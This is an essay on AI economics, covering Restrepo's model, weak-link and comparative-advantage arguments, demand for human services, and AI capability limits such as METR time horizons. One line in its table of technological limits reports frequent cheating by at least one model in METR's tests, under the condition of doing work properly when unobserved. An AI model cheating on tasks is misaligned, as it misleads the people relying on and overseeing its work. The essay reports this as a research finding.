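A worker's wage equals the value that one more such worker adds to output. For someone with skill s in work that AI also does, this is A × CEU(s), where A is the value a unit of compute produces and CEU(s) is the number of units needed to do the same work. If a unit of compute produces $2 of output and replacing an hour of an electrician's work takes 40 units, the electrician earns $80 an hour. A potter whose craft has not been automated earns less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since at any higher wage AI would make the pots. Everyone's labour keeps some value, because compute used for one job can't do another at the same time.

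The labour share is total wages divided by output:

labour share = Σ CEU(s)H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)).

The share tends to zero because its numerator is fixed and its denominator grows without limit. In the table, A is 1 and all human work together is worth one unit of compute.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
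| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

Wages never fall in the table. They just stop mattering to the total.

Better algorithms have a similar effect to more compute. If every α halved, the same chips could do twice as much work, so A would double while each person's CEU halved. Wages would stay the same, but the labour share would fall by nearly half once compute was large.

Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. Output is then multiplied by the level of technology, which improves as compute grows. Output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30% a year. This is very fast, but growth would be explosive only if compute growth were too. Wages do better in this version because technology also multiplies what each worker adds, and in the same example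 they would grow by 10% a year. The labour share would still tend to zero, since output grows faster than wages.

### Why average wages could be higher than before AI

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy without AI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, then with constant returns to scale they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so the move can't raise it, and these workers must already earn at least as much as they would in the old economy.

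This holds for workers as a group, but individuals whose skills become cheap to replicate can still end up much worse off. Restrepo's baseline is also an economy with no useful compute, which isn't quite today's economy. In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

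Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone's inhabitants have to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy. Restrepo replies that AI might increase the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, people's combined income from wages and these resources would still rise. This reply assumes that people continue to own the resources. If they didn't, AI systems could outbid them for necessities, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

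### A general strike

Restrepo closes with a comparison much like the withdrawal test. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes, but in the AGI economy people would not be missed.

Suppose compute supplies 99 units of resources and all human work supplies 1. If everyone went on strike, output would fall by 1%, and if only half of them did, it would fall by 0.5%.

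If labour and compute multiply each other, as in the textbook formula Y = Q^0.4 × L^0.6, output falls by about a third when half the workers stop and to zero when all of them stop, even though the labour share is only 60%. This is because each worker's wage reflects the output lost if that worker alone left, and each further departure reduces output by more than the last. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the losses no longer grow in this way, and the labour share equals the share of output that a general strike would remove.

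A real strike in the AGI economy could temporarily do more damage than the 1% figure implies, because that figure assumes compute moves instantly to the abandoned work. If people were doing a third of the repairs to the power grid and all stopped at once, a third of the repairs would go undone until AI systems took over. The strikers would have some bargaining power until then, perhaps for months if replacing them meant building robots, or for minutes if it meant running more copies of a program.

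People who failed the withdrawal test in this way could still pass the steering test. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's production function combines how work becomes goods with how much people value those goods. The economy in the model therefore produces what people want by assumption. It no longer needs human workers, but human wants still determine what counts as output. Whether they would continue to do so depends partly on who owns the compute.

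### Which assumptions matter

Thompson and colleagues object to Restrepo's definition of AGI because they doubt that AI could replace all human work, since people watch sport to see other people struggle and win. But they also show that growth doesn't require AI to do every task, only some set of tasks that can make output grow without limit by themselves. They give an example of an economy in which any single task could do this even if the others didn't grow at all. Footballers could then keep their jobs forever without growth depending on them. Their objection therefore makes it easier to conclude that growth could stop depending on human labour.

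In his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo gives a different answer about arts and sport. Cultures value different things, so Tom Brady, the American football star, "would be a poor Colombian". Restrepo finds it hard to see how anything valued for such cultural reasons could be a bottleneck. Even if everyone thought some human art infinitely valuable, only a select few would earn growing wages from it.

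Thompson and colleagues' criticism of constant returns to scale is more damaging to the results about growth. Doubling compute and labour won't double output if the economy also needs rare earth minerals and can't get more of them. Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for workers. A shortage of minerals would slow growth and enrich mine owners, but it wouldn't make people more necessary, because human effort can't replace the minerals either.

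Constant returns could also fail because of what people want. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If they insisted on getting these from other people, wages might keep up with total income and the labour share might never approach zero. Thompson and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, but they note that Restrepo's production function excludes such shifts in demand, as well as goods people want only because others can't have them. It also leaves out the satisfaction people get from working.

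Other economists have kept the framework but restored a human bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some bottlenecks are physical. If even one essential physical task has an infinite α, meaning that no amount of compute can automate it, human labour persists. If compute eventually stops growing, a very high but finite α can be enough to preserve it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as verifying what AI has done. On this account, running AI agents faster than people can verify their work produces "counterfeit utility", which looks like output but erodes the economy's capital. People "will indeed be missed", because someone has to decide what the agents should do, check their work and accept liability.

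Both papers reject Restrepo's premise that AI could eventually do all work at a finite cost, so the dispute is about technology rather than economics. If AI could also do the physical work or the checking, Restrepo's conclusion would hold. If it couldn't, the economy would still need people, but perhaps not many. A few million inspectors could then halt the economy by striking, while a strike by everyone else would have little effect.

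### The limit and the present

All of Restrepo's long-run results describe what happens as compute grows forever, so they would be true whether the labour share fell to 1% in twenty years or in two thousand.

Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ flops (arithmetic operations per second) and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, though a later passage starts the range at 10¹⁵. With eight billion people, all human brains together total roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ flops. Today's computers therefore have far more capacity than any one brain, but thousands to millions of times less than all human brains combined. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could reach 10⁵⁴ flops in the long run, about 10²⁶ times the capacity of all human brains even at the top of the range.

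Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a newer figure for AI chips, equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²². If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, reaching the 99-to-1 ratio of the strike example would take between 16 and 26 more doublings. That assumption is very uncertain, because a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computation than a brain, and an AI system might need far more than a brain to fold laundry. The number of doublings needed depends on α, and nobody knows its eventual value for most work.

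Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing so reliably. Annual improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which do most AI computation, sustained their gains for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate, and improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress stalled, more compute would cost proportionally more, and the economy might stop adding it. In the table above, an economy that stopped at nine units of compute would have a labour share of 10% permanently.

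People may keep doing work that AI can already do for as long as employing them is cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite Svanberg and co-authors' 2024 estimate that, for many tasks computer vision could do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. The estimate covers only computer vision, so it is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt general-purpose AI.

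Production could stop depending on human labour gradually or in sudden steps. If compute is scarce, firms automate the least compute-intensive tasks first, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If the scarce factor is knowledge of how to automate, each breakthrough displaces people suddenly. Those who do the remaining bottleneck work may earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do the last of their tasks. High wages can therefore be a sign that people are still essential, but they don't show how long that will last.

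### Production in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The figure was 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), but the two aren't comparable because the bureau has since changed its question. It used to ask about AI in producing goods and services. When it began asking about any business function in November 2025, measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Federal Reserve 2026). Firms that use AI are also larger than average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the firms in that 18% accounted for 32% of employment.

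Most firms use AI but don't depend on it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

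In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit.

Employers have also been poor at predicting job losses. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year. In the Census Bureau's most recent survey results, reported by Tabarrok, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over six months, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% saw no change.

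Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. These figures don't give AI's net effect on employment, since companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the construction jobs show that the growth of compute, which Restrepo's model takes as given, currently depends on human labour. A general strike would stop that growth as well as most of today's production, and this would remain true until AI and robots could build data centres too.

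Studies disagree on whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. The Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Entry-level work may well be changing, but causes other than AI could explain part of the change. Even if AI had a large effect on young workers, the economy could still depend completely on older ones.

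The change in the labour share is clearer. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics’ *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This figure covers nonfarm businesses, about three-quarters of the US economy, so it isn't directly comparable with the share near 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the labour share at 63.9% in early 2000, so the decline began long before generative AI. Productivity growth also shows no sign of a break, averaging 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

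The 53% labour share understates how much output depends on people. In Restrepo's limit, the labour share would equal the share of output lost in a general strike, but in an economy that still has human bottlenecks, a strike would reduce output by far more than the wages people earn. The labour share can also fall because employers gain bargaining power over workers who are still just as necessary.

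Employment figures have the opposite weakness. In Restrepo's AGI economy everyone might have a job, so low unemployment wouldn't be evidence that production still needs people. Measuring how much output falls when people stop working would give more direct evidence. For example, if strikes reduced cargo traffic less and less at heavily automated ports, but as much as before at other ports, the dockers at the automated ports would be failing the withdrawal test.

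## Economic limits on replacing people

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero once AI can do every kind of work. But if people keep even a few essential tasks that machines can never take over, nearly all income eventually goes to people, who also keep the power to halt production.

Other economists accept that machines may become better at everything but still expect people to earn a living. Some argue from comparative advantage that there will still be work worth paying people to do. Others expect customers to want certain services from a person. These arguments support much weaker conclusions about people's influence on society than about their income.

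### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, a set of rubber seals, brittle. As Conversable Economist recounts, the accident partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product, however well the other tasks are done. Economists call such a task a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks. People or machines, including AI, can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how well extra output of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so every task is essential.

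The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Suppose machines do a share s_a of the tasks and people do the remaining share, s_h. Let x_a and x_h be how much machines and people get done at each of their tasks. Then total output is

Y = 1/(s_a/x_a + s_h/x_h).

This is also the formula for average speed on a journey. Someone who walks half the distance and covers the other half instantly only doubles their average speed. Similarly, if people keep half the tasks and x_h is 1, output cannot exceed 2, however good the machines are. If people keep 1% of the tasks, the limit is 100.

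| Machine output per task | Total output if people keep half the tasks | Total output if people keep 1% | People's share of income if they keep 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 91 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100 | 100% |

In every row of the table, total output falls to zero if people stop working, because x_h is then zero. People are therefore as indispensable when they do 1% of the tasks as when they do half. Their pay also rises as machines improve, because their work is the only thing still scarce.

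If machines learned to do the last 1% of tasks, output would no longer have a ceiling, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero, as in Restrepo's model. People would go from completely passing the withdrawal test to failing it, possibly just after their share of income had peaked. High wages would help bring this about, because they give firms a strong reason to automate the remaining tasks.

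The ceilings in the table assume that the number of people at each task stays the same. If everyone from the other 99% of tasks moved to the last 1% and did the work equally well, x_h would rise to 100 and the ceiling to 10,000. A general strike would still reduce output to zero, but a strike by a few workers might achieve very little because so many others could do the same job.

### Three possible futures

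Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. σ should be no higher than these estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of automating more tasks.

A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing has become so cheap that total spending on it has lagged behind the rest of the economy, as one would expect if other tasks were holding output back. AI may be changing this. In a June 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though technology had improved and there was much more compute. One chip's rental price is weak evidence against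 a 25-year trend, but the increase is what we would expect if AI were creating uses for compute faster than factories could supply it.

How much AI could raise output depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti imagine AI doing a third of the economy's work, roughly all cognitive labour, with unlimited productivity. Total output would rise by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3 and by half if it were 0.5, but it would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

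The model is calibrated on US private business since 1950. Government statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed at least a hundred essential tasks per sector and judged which of them machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. For the model to fit the growth statistics, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum would be only 0.1 points, so the estimate is fragile.

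Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation, and simulate three long-run cases.

| Tasks left to people | Growth in the long run | Capital's share of income | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after some date | Explodes | 100% | 0% |
| 3% forever | Slows to 0.5% a year | 0% | 100% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Accelerates, to 19% a year or without limit | About 36% | About 64% |

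In the second case, growth settles at the rate at which people get better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti guessed the 0.5% figure by introspection. In the third case, growth settles at 19% if automation continues at its historical pace, and explodes if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

In the third case, people's wages would stay at about 64% of income while the tasks they did shrank to a thousandth of the total and then a millionth. Those tasks would still be enough for people to pass the withdrawal test, but anyone using the labour share to detect irrelevance could not tell how few were left.

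Growth would not give much warning either. At the historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk on an earlier version, reports that full automation at that pace takes about two centuries to produce infinite income, the point where growth exceeds what the model can describe. At the computer industry's pace, this happens before 2060. The numbers are preliminary and have already changed. In the fast case, growth by 2040 approaches 10% in the March 2026 version and reaches 13% in the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

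### Getting round the last human task

Most critics of the model accept its arithmetic but doubt that people will remain the bottleneck for so long. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model assumes new ideas improve machines across the board, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks that were holding them up. If electricians became the most expensive part of building a data centre, the reward for developing a robot electrician would be very large.

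Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. This would directly relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. AI may also change how discoveries are made, in which case parameters estimated from the past forty years or more are a poor guide. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

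Coey also objects that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, although many people now work jointly with AI. If better machines also made people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, growth could be much faster than Jones and Tonetti predict while people remained essential. Fast growth alone therefore doesn't show that people have become dispensable.

The blog Bayesian Investor attributes the disagreement to different expectations about robots. It predicts that robots will be able to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, while the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. Some weak links would remain after that, such as energy, but most would not be human. On this view σ stops mattering for people, because an electricity shortage would limit output without making anyone's work more necessary.

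The same post disputes which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may continue for decades to do work such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. The post argues that economic expansion won't require whatever work resists automation.

This seems right for several of the examples. Today, if every kindergarten closed, many parents would have to stay at home and chip factories would be short of staff. But a chip factory without human staff would carry on as before. The model can't represent this difference because it combines all goods into a single output, so in the model a permanent shortage of footballers would eventually hold back chip production.

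In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell describes an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but the goods people consume still require some human labour. Wages could then stay high because people want what other people make, even though the stock of machines would grow just as fast if everyone went on strike. The need for human labour would protect people's income and their influence over what they consume, but not over how much land and energy goes to machines.

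Firms can also redesign production to avoid a task that needs a person. A builder who can't automate the rewiring of old houses might put up new ones with wiring that robots can reach. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. They show that it isn't always best to give each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. Suppose a person is slightly better than AI at the fifth of nine steps. Breaking the chain to hand the work over and take it back may cost more than the improvement is worth.

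How much influence people get from a weak link depends on the task. Essential electricians could stop construction by refusing to work, but they couldn't decide what gets built unless they agreed on a demand. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones describes a different kind of weak link, in which computers invert matrices (a routine mathematical operation) very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If the last human task were deciding what the machines should do, people would pass the steering test as well, but the economics doesn't imply that this task would be the last to be automated.

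### Reports and haircuts

Comparative advantage would apply even after machines became better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 reports or 50 haircuts, while a person can produce 1 report or 2 haircuts. Each haircut by the AI system displaces two reports, while each haircut by the person displaces only half a report, so the person should cut hair.

An AI system that must provide two haircuts in an hour has time left to write 96 reports. If a person spends that hour cutting the hair instead, the system can write 100. The person's hour is therefore worth 4 reports, or 0.04 hours of AI time, and the person earns that much as long as AI systems also cut some of the hair. If there are enough barbers to meet the whole demand, competition could push their pay down to as little as one report an hour, which they could also earn by writing reports themselves.

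This result still holds if AI improves. If AI became ten times as productive at both jobs, the person's hour would be worth only 0.004 AI-hours, but AI would still produce 4 reports in that time.

Whether that is a living wage depends on what 4 reports will buy. If an hour of AI time rents for $1,000, the barber earns $40 an hour. If it rents for $10, the barber earns 40 cents an hour, or $9.60 for working a full 24 hours. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. For example, people still keep horses for entertainment, but they keep far fewer than they did before the car.

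The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay he reposted on Noahpinion after two years, he makes the same point as Restrepo, that compute used for one job can't be used for another. He argues that more compute doesn't end the need to choose between uses, because a richer society also finds more valuable things to do with it.

### Competing for land and energy

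Smith's argument works only if the main limit on AI is something people don't need, such as microchips. It fails if the main limit is land or energy, which people and data centres both use.

Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive for a day could instead run an AI system for an hour, and that chips cost almost nothing. The system's owner would pay up to the value of one AI-hour for these resources. A barber earns the value of only 0.32 AI-hours in an eight-hour day, so they would be outbid and couldn't afford to live, even though they still have a comparative advantage in haircuts.

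If chips are so scarce that they account for 90% of the cost of AI time, the owner can offer only 0.1 AI-hours for the same land and energy, and the barber can easily outbid that. Expensive chips therefore protect human wages, and that protection would end if chips became cheap. Smith thinks they will stay expensive, citing Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But AI and robots might learn to build chip factories too, which could bring that cost down.

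Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI could push wages below what people need to survive because, unlike earlier machines, it could replace people in physical work and in any new tasks that arise. Restrepo's result about average wages doesn't rule this out, because that result also fails if people must compete for scarce land and energy.

Smith acknowledges the danger and compares it to what happened to horses, which lost out when the urban land and human time they needed went to other uses. He also notes that farming businesses take most of the water from the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short, and that growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to step in before AI's demand for energy starves anyone, by taxing AI's owners or restricting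 data centres.

Governments may well do so, but then politics, not comparative advantage, protects people's income. The argument can't reassure anyone who fears that people will also lose influence over governments.

Comparative advantage may not even guarantee employment, because the haircut example assumes that hiring someone adds no overhead. Each hour of the barber's work saves 0.04 AI-hours, or 2.4 minutes. If booking, supervising and correcting the barber took longer than that, hiring them would use more AI time than it saved. In the interview with Patel, Trammell agrees that this could happen. Companies now hesitate to use AI for part of a job if its mistakes would spoil the rest. Once production runs at the speed and quality of AI, they might hesitate to use people for the same reason.

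A strike by all the barbers would have as little influence as the general strike in Restrepo's model. With a thousand hours of AI time for each hour of human work, the barbers' strike would reduce output by 0.004%. The barbers would also have no say in what the reports were about. Comparative advantage explains why people might still find work in an economy that could do without them, but it gives them no power to change the economy's direction.

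### When the customer wants a person

Machines can't fully replace people, however capable they are, in services where customers pay partly for a person to do the work. Couples may mind if a robot conducts their wedding, for example. Horses were easier to replace because they were valued for pulling carts, and customers didn't mind when an engine did that instead.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls these services the relational sector and expects it to absorb spending and employment as AI makes other things cheap. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people can eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. Richer people already buy more personal services. In 2022, the top fifth of US households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap was much larger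 for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

Imas's main example is Starbucks, which tried automating more of its coffee-making and then went back to hiring more baristas per store. But the company told Fortune (2026) that it uses AI where this improves craft, connection with customers and the rhythm of the coffeehouse, adding, "If it does that, we scale it." A firm that keeps baristas because customers like them would presumably stop keeping them if customers' preferences changed.

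Some experimental evidence points to a lasting preference for human work. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Describing a print as the only copy rather than one of many raised its value by 44% if it was human-made and by 21% if it was AI-generated. Apparently, AI involvement made even a unique print seem reproducible. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse.

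Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 people about 940 occupations, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. Respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. The study's abstract, reproduced in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which don't. According to Harvard D3, respondents rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even if AI were better, faster and cheaper.

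The study suggests that the demand is real but narrow, since only a small set of occupations remained off-limits. It also measures what people say they approve of, which may differ from what they do. Someone who never goes to church may still find it repugnant to replace priests, and a parent who objects to robot childcare might reconsider if human childcare cost ten times as much.

### How large could this demand become?

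Even a mild taste for human services could, in theory, dominate the economy. Trammell illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But machines can multiply and people can't. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect the value of one more unit of each, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then the person has nearly all the machine-made goods they could want and spends almost everything on concerts and massages.

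Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero in the long run. People may never get enough of some things machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Part of the spending will go to natural beaches and other things nobody can make more of, and part to contests such as lawsuits and arms races, where each side wants more than the other has. Machines will also produce goods that don't exist yet. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that once people had enough yurts, yogurt and horses, they would spend all their money on singers. People became vastly richer, but they bought cars and telephones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

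Human services also take time to enjoy. Most people wouldn't watch a film they found dull even if the ticket were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes much better than anything a human performer can offer, people who spend an evening at the theatre will give up an evening of better entertainment. Trammell shows that in a simple model the demand for human services can fall to zero for this reason, even among people who like them and can easily afford them.

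Present spending doesn't show how much of the demand for workers is specifically for human beings. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality, and puts its US employment at nearly 50 million. But many of those people have jobs because no machine can yet lift a patient or control a classroom. Researchers would need data on how much more customers pay for a human when a machine does the job equally well, and Imas says in the interview that such data doesn't exist.

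The two economists disagree less than it first appears, because Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial, at least in rich countries. That would keep many people in work, provided their customers had money to spend.

### Does such work steer anything?

If all baristas went on strike, people would miss their coffee and conversation, but factories and data centres that ran without people would be unaffected. Patel describes a machine economy that forms a closed loop in this way, while people spend part of their income on its products. Workers in the relational sector would pass the withdrawal test for little beyond the services they provide.

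Teachers, clergy and therapists affect what other people believe and want. Teachers might, for example, persuade a generation of pupils that society should build fewer data centres. Whether fewer get built would depend on whether voters, customers or owners can still affect that decision. If they can't, human teachers could keep their jobs and their pupils' respect for centuries without affecting how society develops.

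## Technological limits on replacing people

People remain indispensable as long as there is even one essential task that AI cannot do. In late 2026 there are several, though AI is improving quickly at some of them. The table lists seven conditions that AI would have to meet before society could run without human work.

| Condition | What would remove the limit | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long tasks | Finishing projects that take people months or years | Even odds on some software tasks that take a person 27 hours |
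| Reliability | Almost no uncorrected errors over thousands of steps | Dependable only on much shorter tasks |
| Research | Choosing, running and interpreting experiments unaided | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI |
| Physical work | Robots that cope with unfamiliar places and broken equipment | 96% success at sorting parts in a factory trial |
| Judgement | Good decisions where nobody can soon check the answer | Short of human performance on some open-ended tasks |
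| Conduct | Doing the work properly when nobody is watching | Frequent cheating by at least one model in METR's tests |
| Self-supply | Making chips, electricity and spare parts without people | Human workers at nearly every stage |

### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon" to measure how much AI can do by itself. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from task length, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures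 the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

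The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because horizons double so quickly, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

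Assuming that each doubling is equally hard is riskier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take people months could include other easy or hard stretches, but nobody has comparable data on them.

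Forecasters have struggled to predict time horizons even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

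A long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a whole job. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. Someone who has worked on the same software for years would finish many of the tasks sooner. The tasks are also unusually tidy, because a program must be able to score them. AI agents did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

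### Reliability

An employee who failed at half their assignments would soon lose the job. Tasks with more steps are harder to complete, because the chance of completing n steps without an error is rⁿ, where r is the chance of getting each step right.

| Success per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the length of task that an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do reliably. If the agent had even odds of finishing a 27-hour task and were equally likely to fail in every minute, it would succeed 80% of the time at 8.7-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at 23-minute tasks. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar pace. If they do, the agent's successors would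 be 99% reliable at 27-hour tasks after about six more doublings, or 22 months.

Errors compound over long tasks, but less so when workers can catch their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right also notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Human organisations similarly use inspectors and second signatures to make up for fallible staff.

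A model's failures on repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. METR looked at its results on such tasks and found that it always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making ten attempts and always picking the best one would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed. An average success rate of 50% can therefore include tasks that a company still needs people to do every time.

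### Research

AI systems that did research well could loosen all the other limits by developing more reliable successors and better robots. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of this ability. Of the research tasks that staff gave OpenAI's agents and that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

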